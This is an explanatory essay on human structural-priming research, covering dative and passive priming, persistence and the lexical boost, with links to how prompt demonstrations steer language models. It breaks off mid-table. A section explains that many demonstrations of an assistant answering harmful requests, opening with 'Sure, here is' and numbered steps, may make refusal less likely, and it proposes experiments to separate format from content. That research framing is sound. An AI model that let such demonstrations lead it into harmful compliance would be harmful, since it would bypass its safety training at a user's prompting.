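# What structural priming predicts about how the format of demonstrations steers language models

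## Structural priming and in-context demonstrations: the background

Structural priming is people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have recently heard or read. Someone who has just heard a passive sentence is more likely to produce one, even when talking about something else. Psychologists have studied the effect experimentally since the 1980s, mostly to find out how the mind represents grammar. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also tend to continue patterns in the text they receive, and users exploit this by putting worked examples before a request. The research on people may therefore help predict how the form of those examples affects the model's response.

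Much of that research uses the dative alternation, the choice English speakers have between a double-object sentence ("gave the man the book") and a prepositional dative ("gave the book to the man"). It suits experiments because the two versions mean nearly the same thing and neither sounds odd. If an unrelated sentence leads a speaker to switch from one version to the other, the speaker's intended message is unlikely to be the reason.

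### Bock's experiment

Researchers had noticed structural repetition in ordinary talk well before anyone tested it. *Structural Priming* (Pickering and Ferreira, 2008) reviews the early evidence, which includes a study of burglars talking over walkie-talkies and an analysis of interviews in which a passive was more likely if another had occurred in the previous five utterances. But repetition in natural conversation can have explanations other than priming. For example, a speaker who produces several passives in a row may be talking formally.

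In 1986 the psychologist Kathryn Bock published an experiment designed to rule out such explanations. Participants believed they were taking a memory test. *The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000) describes the method. Participants go through a long, apparently random list of sentences and pictures and decide whether each item has appeared before. They also repeat every sentence aloud and describe every picture, supposedly to help them remember. At certain points in the list, a sentence called the prime comes just before a picture called the target. The target shows an event that a speaker could describe with either of two structures, and participants may word the description as they like.

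One of Bock's primes was "A rock climber sold some cocaine to an undercover agent". Other participants heard the double-object version, "A rock climber sold an undercover agent some cocaine". Participants then described a picture, such as one of a man reading to a boy. They were more likely to say "the man is reading a story to the boy" after the prepositional prime, and "the man is reading the boy a story" after the double-object prime. Active and passive sentences gave the same pattern. People were more likely to say that a church was being struck by lightning if they had just repeated the passive "The referee was punched by one of the fans" than the active "One of the fans punched the referee".

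Some descriptions don't help with such a count because they use neither structure. When Bock and Griffin had students describe similar pictures without primes, the students used one of the two dative forms for the typical dative picture only 54% of the time. Of those dative descriptions, 43% were prepositional and 57% were double-object, and priming is a shift in this split.

Nothing in the task rewarded copying. The prime and the picture were unrelated in meaning, and there was no conversational partner to please. The effect also didn't depend on trying to remember the primes. Bock and Griffin report that it was larger in the two Bock experiments that gave people no reason to remember the primes than in the one that did. Dell and Ferreira (2016), in *Thirty years of structural priming*, recall a famous psychologist who refused to believe the results because they would have meant that the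 mind handles syntax separately from meaning.

### Separating structure from words, rhythm and meaning

That psychologist had some grounds for suspicion, because a prepositional dative differs from a double-object sentence in more than its structure. It contains the word "to", has a different rhythm, and mentions the thing given before the recipient. Speakers might be repeating any of these features.

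Word repetition was the most obvious candidate explanation for priming. In a 1982 telephone experiment, Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter asked Dutch shopkeepers, in Dutch, either "At what time do you close?" or "What time do you close?" The shopkeepers tended to include the preposition in their reply when the question had included it. They may have been copying a structure or just the word "at". Bock tested the same possibility for datives in 1989, comparing primes with "to" (a secretary taking a cake to her boss) and primes with "for" (baking a cake for her boss). Prepositional descriptions of the target pictures all required "to". Pickering and Ferreira report that both kinds of prime increased the use of prepositional datives equally.

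*Framing sentences* (Bock and Loebell, 1990) tested whether meaning or rhythm could explain structural priming. In the first experiment's example, a wealthy widow gave an old Mercedes to the church, gave the church an old Mercedes, or drove an old Mercedes to the church. The third sentence has the same order of phrases as the first, which is a prepositional dative, but the church is the car's destination rather than its recipient. If speakers repeat the order of roles in an event (giver, gift, recipient), the third sentence should have primed prepositional datives less well than the first, but speakers produced as many after either one.

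To test the role of rhythm, Bock and Loebell compared "Susan brought a book to Stella" with "Susan brought a book to study". The two sound much alike, but "to" introduces a verb in the second. Only the Stella sentence led people to produce more prepositional datives. The researchers concluded that speakers build sentences on frames that are comparatively independent of both meaning and sound.

Ziegler and Snedeker (2018) challenge that conclusion. They point out that meaning could also explain the widow result, if the mind sorts roles broadly enough to treat a recipient and a destination as the same kind of thing. The driving and giving sentences share both the syntax and the broad role, so the experiment cannot show which one causes the priming. Bock and Loebell also reported that sentences about location, such as one about a foreigner loitering by a traffic light, prime passives. But their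 location sentences all contained "by", as full passives do. When Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *How abstract is syntax?* with other prepositions, as in a sentence about a plane that has landed "near" the control tower, the priming of passives disappeared. They argue that rhythm, shared word forms and several aspects of meaning might together explain most, and possibly all, of the evidence for priming by structure alone.

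On the other side, Dell and Ferreira cite experiments in Mandarin, a language whose words carry few markers of grammar, in which structure primed independently of meaning. Meaning can also prime. Pickering and Ferreira describe an experiment in which "a boat carried five people" made speakers more likely to use an inanimate subject in their next sentence ("an alarm clock awakened a boy"), regardless of syntax. There is probably no single effect, and a sentence can prime several of the decisions that go into producing the next. Smith and Wheeldon (2001) reached this conclusion in *Syntactic priming in spoken sentence production*, and it still seems the most sensible one. The structure of a sentence can influence a speaker even when the main words and the topic change, but whether it can do so independently of all meaning remains in dispute.

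Researchers also disagree about what causes priming. Some attribute it to residual activation, meaning the structure is still active in memory, and others to error-driven learning, in which each sentence adjusts the expectations it violated (Zhang, Bernolet and Hartsuiker, 2020, *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence*). Any account also has to explain the lexical boost, the increase in priming when prime and target share a word such as the verb.

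### Language models and demonstrations

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training to make the tokens that come next in real text more probable.

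They also depend on the context, which is all the text available to the model: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest request. A user can include demonstrations, which are worked examples, usually a request with a response. Someone who wants translations might supply three English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a fourth English sentence. The model will very probably continue in French. This is in-context learning, a change in the model's behaviour in response to its prompt, with no change to its weights. The effect ends when the demonstrations are no longer in the context.

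Training a model only to predict text doesn't specifically teach it to treat a request for a nerve-agent recipe differently from a request for a bread recipe, so developers train it further. They commonly start by collecting requests and the responses they want, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjusting the weights to make such responses more probable. People or other models then compare alternative responses, and developers adjust the weights again to favour the better ones. Afterwards the model mostly complies with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. But it still computes the probability of a refusal from the entire context, so refusal may become less likely if the context contains several demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

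### Probability, odds and surprisal

Studies of people and of models report their results as probabilities, odds, odds ratios or surprisal. If an outcome has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a reader or model gave to what came next. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability ¼ has a surprisal of 2 bits.

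According to Dell and Ferreira's summary, about 60% of the shopkeepers' replies included the preposition when the question did, and about 40% when it did not.

| Question | Probability of a reply with "at" | Odds | Surprisal of a reply with "at" | Surprisal of a reply without "at" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At what time do you close?" | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits |
| "What time do you close?" | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits |

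The odds ratio is 1.50 divided by 0.67, or 2.25. Its natural logarithm, the log odds ratio, is 0.81.

Odds allow comparisons between outcomes that start from very different levels, though they are more awkward than percentages. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises a structure's frequency from 40% to 60%, but it raises an outcome that starts at 1% to only 2.2%. The second change looks trivial beside the first when measured in percentage points. This matters for harmful compliance, which may start close to zero in a well-trained model.

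Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, pooled the results of 73 journal articles, beginning with Bock's, using log odds ratios. When prime and target shared no content words, they found an average odds ratio of 1.67, enough to raise the probability of choosing the primed structure from 50% to about 63%. For children, Kumarage, Donnelly and Kidd (2024), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming experiments in children*, found an overall log odds ratio of 1.44, which would raise the same probability from 50% to 81%.

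With people, researchers have to estimate these probabilities by counting. With a model they can often compute them. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given everything before it, and so the surprisals of the words simply add up. To measure priming, a researcher takes two versions of a target sentence, X and Y, and computes the probability of each after a prime of either kind:

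log odds ratio = log [P(X after an X prime) / P(Y after an X prime)] − log [P(X after a Y prime) / P(Y after a Y prime)]

The subtraction removes any standing preference for one structure. A prepositional dative contains an extra word, which tends to lower its probability, and a model may favour one structure regardless of what came before. Both influences appear in both terms of the subtraction, so they cancel as long as they do not depend on the prime.

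### Form and content

If a demonstration affects a model the way a prime affects a speaker, its form should shape the response. Here, content means what a demonstration says or does, and form means how it is worded and laid out, including its sentence structures, opening phrase, length, and whether it is a numbered list or a paragraph.

One weakness of the comparison is that Bock gave her participants no reason to copy, while users put demonstrations in a prompt so that the model will follow them. Training text is also full of lists and dialogues whose entries share a format, so continuing the format is usually good prediction. A model may therefore reproduce a layout for reasons that have little to do with how people plan sentences. The human findings can still suggest what behaviour to expect, such as when copying should grow stronger and when it should fade, and researchers can test those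 expectations without assuming that people and models share a mechanism.

Form is harder to separate from behaviour when the behaviour is refusal. "Gave the man the book" and "gave the book to the man" describe the same event and differ in little but form. A refusal and a compliant answer differ in what they do, and usually in form too. Refusals tend to be short and to open with an apology or "I can't help with that", while compliant answers often begin "Sure, here is" and continue into numbered steps. Suppose a model sees ten demonstrations of an assistant answering dangerous questions in this style, then answers an eleventh. It may have picked up the opening phrase and the list, or it may have picked up that the assistant in this conversation answers dangerous questions. The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well, much as the widow's drive to the church fitted both a syntactic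 explanation and one based on broad roles.

Experimenters can separate the effects of format and content by varying one and holding the other constant, as Bock and Loebell tried to do. They can demonstrate cheerful, numbered answers to harmless questions and test whether the model then complies with harmful requests more often. They can also keep the harmful answers but rewrite them as plain paragraphs with no stock opening, or word a refusal so that it begins like a compliant reply.

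Such comparisons have to address both whether the model copies the form of a demonstration and whether that copying explains why harmful or safe conduct carries over. These are separate questions, because a model could copy every numbered list it sees and still use a numbered list to refuse. But copying form could also affect content, because a model computes each word from the words before it. If demonstrations make "Sure, here is" a likely opening and the model produces it, a refusal becomes a less natural continuation than it was at the start of the response.

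## How long priming lasts and what shared words add

In Bock's original experiments, the picture came straight after the prime. This works well for detecting priming but can't show how long it lasts. A prime might leave only a brief trace, or it might change how the speaker builds sentences for some time afterwards. To find out which, researchers put unrelated sentences between prime and target and measure how much priming remains. They call the survival of priming across such a gap persistence.

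Priming by structure alone can last through ten sentences, while the lexical boost, the extra priming from a shared verb, has usually disappeared after two. This suggests that the two effects have different causes, since they should fade together if a single process caused both.

### Priming across ten sentences

Bock and Griffin still presented the task as a memory test, but varied the lag, the number of filler sentences between the prime and the picture. The fillers used neither of the structures under study ("The real estate agent blundered", "The books were expensive"). Participants had to repeat and judge the fillers too, so each was a real interruption. No prime shared a content word with the description the researchers expected for its picture.

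The first experiment tested 72 students at lags of 0, 1 and 2, and the second tested 144 students at lags of 0, 4 and 10. The table shows the priming effect in percentage points. For datives, this is the share of prepositional descriptions after a prepositional prime minus the share after a double-object prime. For passives, it is the share of passive descriptions after a passive prime minus the share after an active prime.

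| Experiment | Lag | Approximate time from prime to description | Datives | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 9 seconds | 5 | 6 |
| First | 1 | 15 seconds | 12 | 4 |
| First | 2 | 21 seconds | 14 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 8 seconds | 12 | 16 |
| Second | 4 | 33 seconds | 7 | −5 |
| Second | 10 | 72 seconds | 10 | 5 |

Dative priming hardly changed. With ten sentences between the prime and the description, 48% of dative descriptions were prepositional after a prepositional prime and 38% after a double-object prime. With no sentences in between, the figures were 50% and 38%.

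Priming was much less consistent for passives. It vanished at lag 4 and partly returned at lag 10, which is the main reason the second experiment found no reliable priming overall at lag 4. Chance is the most likely explanation, because memory is unlikely to fail after four sentences and recover after ten, and each student in that experiment described only one picture in each of the 18 conditions. But chance variation that large could also hide a moderate decline. The experiments show that priming can last across ten sentences, while the evidence that it stays equally strong is much weaker.

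The first experiment also provided unplanned evidence for this. Each picture was followed by one more sentence for the memory test, and the next picture of the same kind came ten trials later. Participants matched the structure of that earlier sentence in 52% of their descriptions and used the alternative in 48%, which is a tiny effect.

Other kinds of memory fade much faster than structural priming. One word can make a related word easier to recognise, but Bock and Griffin point out that a single intervening word reduces this benefit by between 30% and almost 100%. Memory for the exact wording of a sentence gets worse after one more sentence. Later studies have reported structural priming after as long as a week.

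However, none of the fillers used the structure that competed with the prime. Bock and Griffin mention earlier experiments in which priming seemed weaker when people had met the competing structure about six trials before. Ten neutral fillers may therefore weaken priming less than one sentence that uses the competing structure.

### Repeating the verb

One of Levelt and Kelter's findings seems to contradict these results. In experiments related to their phone calls to shopkeepers, people's tendency to match the form of a question dropped sharply after one intervening clause. But the matching answers also repeated the question's preposition, and the people who gave them tended to be those who could remember it. Perhaps repeated words have a short-lived effect of their own.

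Pickering and Branigan (1998), in *The Representation of Verbs*, measured how much repeating a verb adds to priming. They gave 36 people in Glasgow booklets of unfinished sentences to complete with whatever came to mind. One fragment read "The racing driver showed the torn overall ...". An overall is usually the thing shown, not the recipient, so most completions were prepositional datives, such as "to the team manager". Another version read "The racing driver showed the helpful mechanic ...", which favours a double-object completion, such as "the damaged tyre". The next fragment, "The patient showed ...", could be completed either way. In half the trials, the first fragment used "gave" instead of "showed", so that prime and target had different verbs.

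| Verb in prime and target | Prime completion | Prepositional target completions | Double-object target completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Prepositional | 47% | 22% |
| Same | Double-object | 29% | 38% |
| Different | Prepositional | 40% | 25% |
| Different | Double-object | 35% | 29% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some people completed the target another way, such as "The patient showed signs of improvement". With the same verb, a matching prime raised prepositional completions by 18 points (47 minus 29) and double-object completions by 16 (38 minus 22). Pickering and Branigan put the average at 17.2 points before rounding, compared with 4.4 for different verbs. The odds ratios calculated from the table are about 2.8 for the same verb and 1.3 for different verbs.

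The second effect was so small that it wasn't statistically reliable across participants. Pickering and Branigan therefore ran another experiment, with 64 people and two primes before each target. The two primes had the same structure, but they and the target all used different verbs. People produced prepositional completions 52% of the time after two prepositional primes and 32% of the time after two double-object primes. So a shared verb isn't necessary for priming, and a second prime may make up for the lack of a shared verb.

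The boost also appears in conversation. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue experiment that Branigan, Pickering and Cleland published in 2000. Participants matched the structure of the previous sentence in about 80% of their picture descriptions when the verb was the same, and in about 65% when it was different.

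Mahowald and colleagues' 2016 meta-analysis gives the best estimate of how much shared content words usually strengthen priming. The average odds ratio was 3.26 with them, about twice the 1.67 without them, as Zhang and colleagues note. If speakers would otherwise choose a structure half the time, priming would raise that to about 77% with shared words and 63% without them.

The meta-analysis also used the distribution of reported p-values to check for publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null ones, and to estimate statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect that exists. Experiments that tested whether a structure primes showed little sign of publication bias and had good power. Those that tested what makes priming stronger or weaker had an average power of only about 53%. Nearly all experiments on how quickly the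 boost fades, or on which words produce it, are of this second kind, so any that report no boost may have missed a small one.

### How residual activation works

Pickering and Branigan explained both priming and the boost by residual activation. In their model, each verb has a node in a mental network. The node represents the verb in general, whatever its tense and whether its subject is singular or plural. Other nodes represent the structures a verb can take, including one for the double object and one for the prepositional dative. "Give", "send" and "show" all connect to both of these. Priming then works as follows:

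1. A speaker says "The man gives the dog a bone". This activates the node for "give", the double-object node and the link between them.
2. The activation starts to decay, but some of it remains when the speaker begins the next sentence.
3. Suppose the next sentence is about a woman sending a present to a boy. "Send" connects to both structure nodes, and the double-object node has a head start because it is still partly active. The speaker is therefore more likely to say "sends a boy a present". This is ordinary priming.
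4. Suppose instead that the woman is giving the boy a present. The link between "give" and the double-object node is still active too, so the head start is larger. This is the lexical boost.

The model also predicts that "shows" should increase priming on a later "showed" as much as "showed" does, because the links belong to the verb in general. Pickering and Branigan tested this by changing the verb's tense, then its aspect ("showed" or "was showing"), then its number ("shows" or "show"). None of these changes reliably reduced priming. With only 24 to 36 participants, each experiment could have missed a small reduction, but changing the verb itself had reduced priming by about three quarters in a sample of similar size.

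The persistence of priming is harder to explain with the model. Activation has to fade for people to speak at all, because otherwise what they had just said would keep competing with what they wanted to say next. In one influential model of speech errors that Bock and Griffin cite, 87% of the activation is gone after one second and all of it after two. But Bock and Griffin's participants still showed priming more than a minute later, after hearing and repeating ten other sentences.

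Residual activation could still explain long-lasting priming if structure nodes decay far more slowly than the nodes for words and sounds. Nothing rules this out, but in the model the boost from a repeated verb also comes from leftover activation. If a structure node stays active for over a minute, its link to the verb might be expected to stay active too. An experiment that varies both the lag and the verb can test this.

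### The boost fades first

Hartsuiker, Bernolet and colleagues report such experiments in *Syntactic priming persists while the lexical boost decays* (2008). People took part in written or spoken dialogues. The first two of the four experiments confirmed that priming occurred and was stronger when prime and target had the same verb. The other two added filler sentences between prime and target. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the results, priming remained robust with up to six fillers. The boost from a shared verb was significant when the target came straight after the prime, but quickly diminished with two or more fillers. Whether people wrote or spoke made no difference.

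In *What children learn from adults' utterances*, Branigan and McLean found the same pattern in three- and four-year-olds. The children played a picture-matching game with an adult. They were more likely to describe a picture with a passive just after the adult had used one, and more likely still if the verb was the same. The boost from repeating the verb was brief, but the priming itself lasted.

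These results are hard to explain by residual activation, which predicts that both effects should fade quickly. The main alternative, error-driven learning, can explain why priming lasts, but its original version did not explain why a shared verb would matter. Hartsuiker and colleagues concluded that priming must involve both a slow mechanism that learns abstract structures and a fast one that depends on words.

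The contrast may be less sharp than the title of their paper implies. Some studies have found that priming without shared words also weakens after a few sentences. Zhang and colleagues describe three pairs of Dutch experiments by Bernolet and others in which this priming had dropped quickly by lags of 2 and 6. *The decay of the lexical boost* (2022), a conference poster, reports a similar decline for noun phrases. In its first experiment, 48 English speakers completed phrases such as "the underlined cat" or "the cat that is underlined". When the nouns differed, priming was significantly weaker with two fillers than with none, but still present. The lasting part of priming may therefore be smaller than an immediate test suggests.

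The boost may also last longer than Hartsuiker and colleagues found. *The lexical boost persists across intervening utterances with sufficient priming input* (2022), another conference poster, used the same kind of phrase and always put two fillers before the target. With a single prime, there was no boost. When the noun was repeated, people used the "underlined cat" structure 87% of the time after a matching prime and 71% after the alternative. With a different noun, the figures were 88% and 71%. In a second experiment, with 56 new participants, two primes preceded each target. The difference was then 27 points with the repeated noun (96% against 69%) and 17 with a different one (92% against 75%).

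The poster's explanation is that a language has few competing structures but many associations between words and structures, so the associations suffer more interference and need more input to last. If that is right, the boost and ordinary priming may differ only in how much repetition they need, which would weaken the case for two separate mechanisms. The evidence comes from one experiment, and the comparison is indirect because different people took part in the one-prime and two-prime versions. Still, the result suggests that the boost's disappearance after two sentences is specific to single primes.

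### Amnesia and explicit memory

If the slow mechanism is learning and the fast one is something else, the obvious candidate is ordinary memory of the sentence. Psychologists distinguish explicit (or declarative) memory, which holds facts and events that a person can consciously recall, from procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle. Franklin Chang and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the boost comes from explicit memory. On this account, speakers briefly remember the prime, a repeated verb reminds them of it, and they reuse its structure. The boost fades as the memory does. Ordinary priming should mostly survive without this memory, because it comes from learning.

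This can be tested in people with anterograde amnesia, who have great difficulty forming new declarative memories but can still acquire skills. In *Memory for Syntax Despite Amnesia* (2008), Ferreira, Bock and colleagues had amnesic patients and matched control speakers repeat a prime, then 0, 1, 6 or 10 neutral sentences, and then describe a picture. Participants then judged whether they had heard the prime before. The patients were profoundly impaired at recognising the primes, but the primes influenced their descriptions as much as the control speakers' descriptions.

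Heyselaar, Segaert and colleagues (2017), in *The role of nondeclarative memory in the skill for language*, point out that the earlier study had only four patients, whose amnesia had different causes. With so few people, a real difference in priming between the two groups could easily go undetected. Heyselaar and colleagues tested 18 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia caused by severe vitamin B1 deficiency, usually in people with chronic alcoholism. Participants had to name the green figure in a picture before the red one, so that they produced either an active or a passive prime. They then described a grey picture however they liked. The researchers never used the same verb twice in succession, so that the control group would not gain an advantage from the extra priming a repeated verb produces.

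The patients showed a priming effect of 12.6% for passives. Unexpectedly, the 18 healthy controls showed none. Heyselaar and colleagues suggest that the controls' declarative memory interfered with their procedural memory, but they proposed this after seeing the result. The study therefore can't show that amnesic patients prime normally, but it does show that people can prime with very poor declarative memory, which matters more for the learning account.

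Neither study shows whether amnesia eliminates the boost. The closest evidence comes from aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage that can also reduce verbal short-term memory. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Man and others in which people with aphasia showed ordinary priming but no boost, whether there were two fillers or none. They also cite an aphasia study with conflicting results.

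Zhang and colleagues tested the explicit-memory account in healthy Dutch speakers. They used the Dutch counterparts of "the nun's hat" and "the hat of the nun", and put arithmetic problems between prime and target. In the priming experiments, people described the target. In the memory experiments, they were told to memorise the structure of the earlier sentence and reuse it. Repeating the noun helped by a similar amount in both tasks. This would be expected if the boost is a form of remembering, although two effects can be the same size without having the same cause.

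The arithmetic provides better evidence because the researchers varied its difficulty while keeping its duration constant. In their first pair of experiments, difficulty had no effect. In the second pair, which had a larger contrast between easy and hard problems, the harder ones reduced both priming and memory. Hard problems would disrupt a memory that people need attention to maintain, but if activation simply decayed with time, they should have been no more disruptive than easy ones.

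Explicit memory may also contribute to priming without shared words. In experiments by Bernolet and others, this priming declined at about the same rate as memory for sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other similarities between prime and target, such as the kind of event or the layout of the picture, can also remind people of the prime. If so, amnesic patients should show somewhat less priming than other people when the target immediately follows the prime. The 2008 study found no such difference, but it had only four patients and so had little chance of finding one.

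### Which repeated words matter

The explicit-memory and residual-activation accounts differ on which repeated words should produce a boost. In Pickering and Branigan's residual-activation model, the boost comes from the link between a structure and its head, the word that determines which structures are possible. The head of "the lawyer handed the celebrity the present" is "handed", so repeating "handed" should strengthen priming but repeating "the lawyer" should not. In the explicit-memory account, a repeated word works as a reminder of the earlier sentence, so repeating "the lawyer" should strengthen priming too.

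Several experiments have found a boost from repeating the verb and none from repeating the subject. But "handed" is right next to the two objects whose order is in question, while "the lawyer" is further away, so the verb's advantage might have come from its position. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) removed this difference by using sentences in which the verb came before the subject. Repeating the verb still gave a boost, and repeating the subject still did not. Position therefore can't explain the verb's advantage, and the result favours models like Pickering and Branigan's.

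Other experiments on English datives conflict with this. In one set, repeating the noun for the giver or the recipient strengthened priming about as much as repeating the verb did, and priming grew with the number of shared content words. Qian, Cheng and Yu (2026), in *Existential priming in L2 Chinese*, tested 105 English-speaking students of Chinese. The target sentences began with a location, followed by a verb and then the thing located there, roughly "on the table lies a book". Repeating the verb helped most and repeating the location also helped, but repeating the final noun had no reliable effect. These learners were using a structure that English speakers seldom need, and they may have relied on familiar words more than native speakers would.

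A boost doesn't require the same word. According to *The use of lexical and syntactic information in language production* (2003), priming between noun phrases was stronger when the nouns were related in meaning, such as "goat" and "sheep", but not when they only sounded alike, such as "ship" and "sheep". Residual activation can explain this if words with related meanings partly activate each other. The finding fits the reminder account less well, because a similar-sounding word can also help people recall something.

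Because these experiments had low power, their failures to find a boost are less informative than their successes. A repeated subject may have a small effect that some studies miss. The reminder account could also allow the verb a larger effect than other words, since the verb is the best clue to which structure is coming. But the account would be hard to reconcile with a subject that has no effect, just as Pickering and Branigan's model is hard to reconcile with a noun that boosts priming as much as the verb does.

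## How priming accumulates and why surprising sentences prime more

If the lasting part of priming is learning, several primes should change a speaker more than one does, and an unexpected structure should change a speaker more than an expected one. Experiments support the first prediction well. The evidence for the second is more mixed, although much of the case for error-driven learning depends on it.

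### Repeated primes

Michael Kaschak and colleagues ran many of the experiments on cumulative priming, the growth of a structural preference as people encounter more primes of the same kind. Hwang (2025), in *Long-term structural priming involves a memory-based mechanism*, describes two that they published in 2006. English speakers completed unfinished sentences, as in Pickering and Branigan's experiments, but in two phases. In the first phase, each fragment steered them to one of the two datives. In the second phase, a fragment that steered them came right before one that they could complete either way. The strength of priming in the second phase depended on the proportion of each structure that people had produced in the first. Later studies also found that speakers use a structure more often the more they have encountered it.

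The preference can carry over to another language. Ninety-six Dutch speakers learned an artificial language in which one dative was three times as common as the other. Those who learned the version with more double objects later produced 10% more double objects in Dutch than those who learned the other version. Immediate priming was weak and occurred only for double objects, the rarer dative in Dutch, whichever dative had been common in the artificial language. The lasting preference therefore reflected what the learners had just been taught, while their response to a single prime seemed to reflect their long experience with Dutch.

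Priming also accumulates in children. Hsu (2019), in *Children’s Adaption to Input Change Using an Abstract Syntactic Representation*, tested Mandarin speakers aged three, four and six on two orders of subject, verb and object. A block of primes with the same structure had a stronger effect than a single prime, and the effect was about as large a day later as immediately afterwards.

### What remains after a week

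Kaschak and colleagues later found that cumulative priming in adults could persist over a week between the primes and the test. Hsu points out that this held when people did the same task in both sessions, so speakers may have learned something narrower than a general preference for one structure, such as which structure is usual in that task.

Other attempts to find effects after a week have had mixed results. Hsu describes a study in which English-speaking five-year-olds who heard and repeated passives produced more of them immediately afterwards, but not a week later. An earlier study had reported priming of passives for up to a month, but its pictures all showed one inanimate thing acting on another, which may encourage passives even without priming.

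Findings on second-language learners also conflict over how long priming lasts. In *Comprehension priming in Chinese EFL learners’ reflexive pronoun interpretation*, priming affected how learners of English understood words such as "himself". The effect grew over the session but was gone a week later. The suggested reason is that learners met only 15 primes, but in another study, 18 sentences with a different structure produced an effect that lasted about a week. Three extra primes seem unlikely to explain the difference. Priming can last a week, but researchers have not yet identified the conditions it depends on.

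### The inverse frequency effect

In Bock's original experiments, passives primed more strongly than actives, although English speakers use actives far more. This is an example of the inverse frequency effect, in which less expected structures prime more strongly. Wei, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Structural Priming and Inverse Preference Effects in L2 Grammaticality Judgment and Production*, list similar results for datives, locations and relative clauses in several languages. Which structure primes more depends on the language. In Dutch, double objects are the rarer dative and prime more strongly, whereas Kaan and Chun (2017) note that American English speakers use prepositional datives less often than double objects.

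In Hwang's experiments, equal numbers of active and passive primes shifted speakers toward the passive, the rarer structure. Mandarin speakers described pictures, completed 12 active and 12 passive primes, then described more pictures without primes. The share of passives rose from 1.9% to 9.3% among the 32 people tested in Mandarin, and from 1.0% to 23.8% among the 35 tested in English, their second language. If both structures primed equally, their effects should have roughly cancelled out.

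These figures have two weaknesses as evidence. No group went without primes, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Actives also made up about 98% of descriptions at the start, so they could hardly become more common. A rare structure will often seem to prime more strongly because it has more room to grow.

Comparing verbs avoids the second problem. "Give" and "pass" both allow either dative, but English speakers use "give" mostly with double objects and "pass" mostly with prepositional datives. "The nurse passed the patient an apple" is therefore a more surprising double object than "The nurse gave the patient an apple". If surprise matters, the sentence with "passed" should be the stronger prime. Both sentences have the same structure, and researchers can measure their effects on the same target.

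Bernolet and Hartsuiker (2010), in *Does Verb Bias Modulate Syntactic Priming?*, tested this in Dutch. They had people describe pictures to find out which dative speakers preferred with each verb, then ran a priming experiment with those verbs. Double-object primes had a stronger effect when the prime's verb usually took a prepositional dative. Segaert, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of verb-bound syntactic preferences on the processing of syntactic structures*, found the same for German speakers' choices of structure.

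Florian Jaeger and Neal Snider used surprisal to measure how unexpected a prime was. If "give" takes a double object in 80% of its datives, roughly the figure in collections of real English, a double object with "give" has a surprisal of 0.32 bits and a prepositional dative has 2.32 bits. Their *Alignment as a consequence of expectation adaptation* (2013) found stronger priming after primes with higher surprisal in conversations, picture descriptions and written sentence completions. According to *Rational Adaptation in Lexical Prediction*, the effect depended on recent experience as well as on the verb's usual preference. A structure that has come up often in the last few minutes is less surprising, so one more example of it should have less effect.

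The overall record is weaker than these studies suggest. Of 24 studies that tested whether primes have a stronger effect when their structure is surprising for their verb, only 10 found a significant effect. Three more found it in part of their data, three had a non-significant result in the expected direction, and eight found no sign of it. Most of the 24 were reanalyses or secondary analyses of experiments designed for another purpose, and those experiments may have been too small or used unsuitable verbs.

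The surprisal figures may also be poor measures of surprise. Most double objects with "give" in real English are short requests with a pronoun, such as "give me that!", so they may be a weak guide to what a listener expects after "The man gave ..." in an experiment. With a measure this rough, a study could easily miss a real effect.

*Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?* is one of the better tests, and reviewers approved its plan before the results were known. It compared 72 children aged five and six with 72 adults. After training, participants shifted towards the dative they had heard in surprising sentences. This shift was significant for both groups together. For the children alone, it was significant only when the researchers excluded those who had already used that dative almost every time. The researchers found no evidence that the learning was specific to the verbs in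 the training sentences. A verb may therefore influence how surprising a sentence is, while the learning applies to the structure in general.

### How error-driven learning works

The best-known explanation of these findings is a computer model by Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock, published in *Becoming Syntactic* (2006). It is a neural network, a system of connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, change with training. The network learns grammar by predicting the next word of a sentence, and Chang and colleagues left this learning switched on while the network processed primes. For a sentence such as "The boy passed the girl the ball", it works as follows:

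1. **Predict.** After "The boy passed the", the network gives each possible next word a probability. Because "pass" usually takes a prepositional dative, words for things, such as "ball", get higher probabilities than words for people.
2. **Compare.** The next word is "girl". The network had given it a low probability, so the difference between the prediction and the actual word is large. This difference is the prediction error.
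3. **Adjust.** The network changes its weights slightly, in the direction that would have made "girl" more probable. A larger error leads to a larger change.
4. **Carry forward.** The new weights remain in use for later sentences. Many of them are shared between verbs, so when the network next has to describe a woman sending a boy a present, it is slightly more likely to use a double object.

In this model, priming comes from the same process by which children acquire grammar. Children learn by adjusting their predictions, and adults show priming because they continue to do so. Priming can persist across ten unrelated sentences between prime and target because those sentences mostly change other weights.

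A simplified version of the adjustment shows why rare structures should prime more. Let p be the probability that a listener gives to a structure just before hearing it. After the structure occurs, the probability rises by a fixed fraction of the error, which is 1 − p:

new p = p + rate × (1 − p)

The table works through one prime of each kind with a rate of 0.1.

| | Common structure | Rare structure |
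|---|---|---|
| Probability before the prime | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Surprisal of the prime | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
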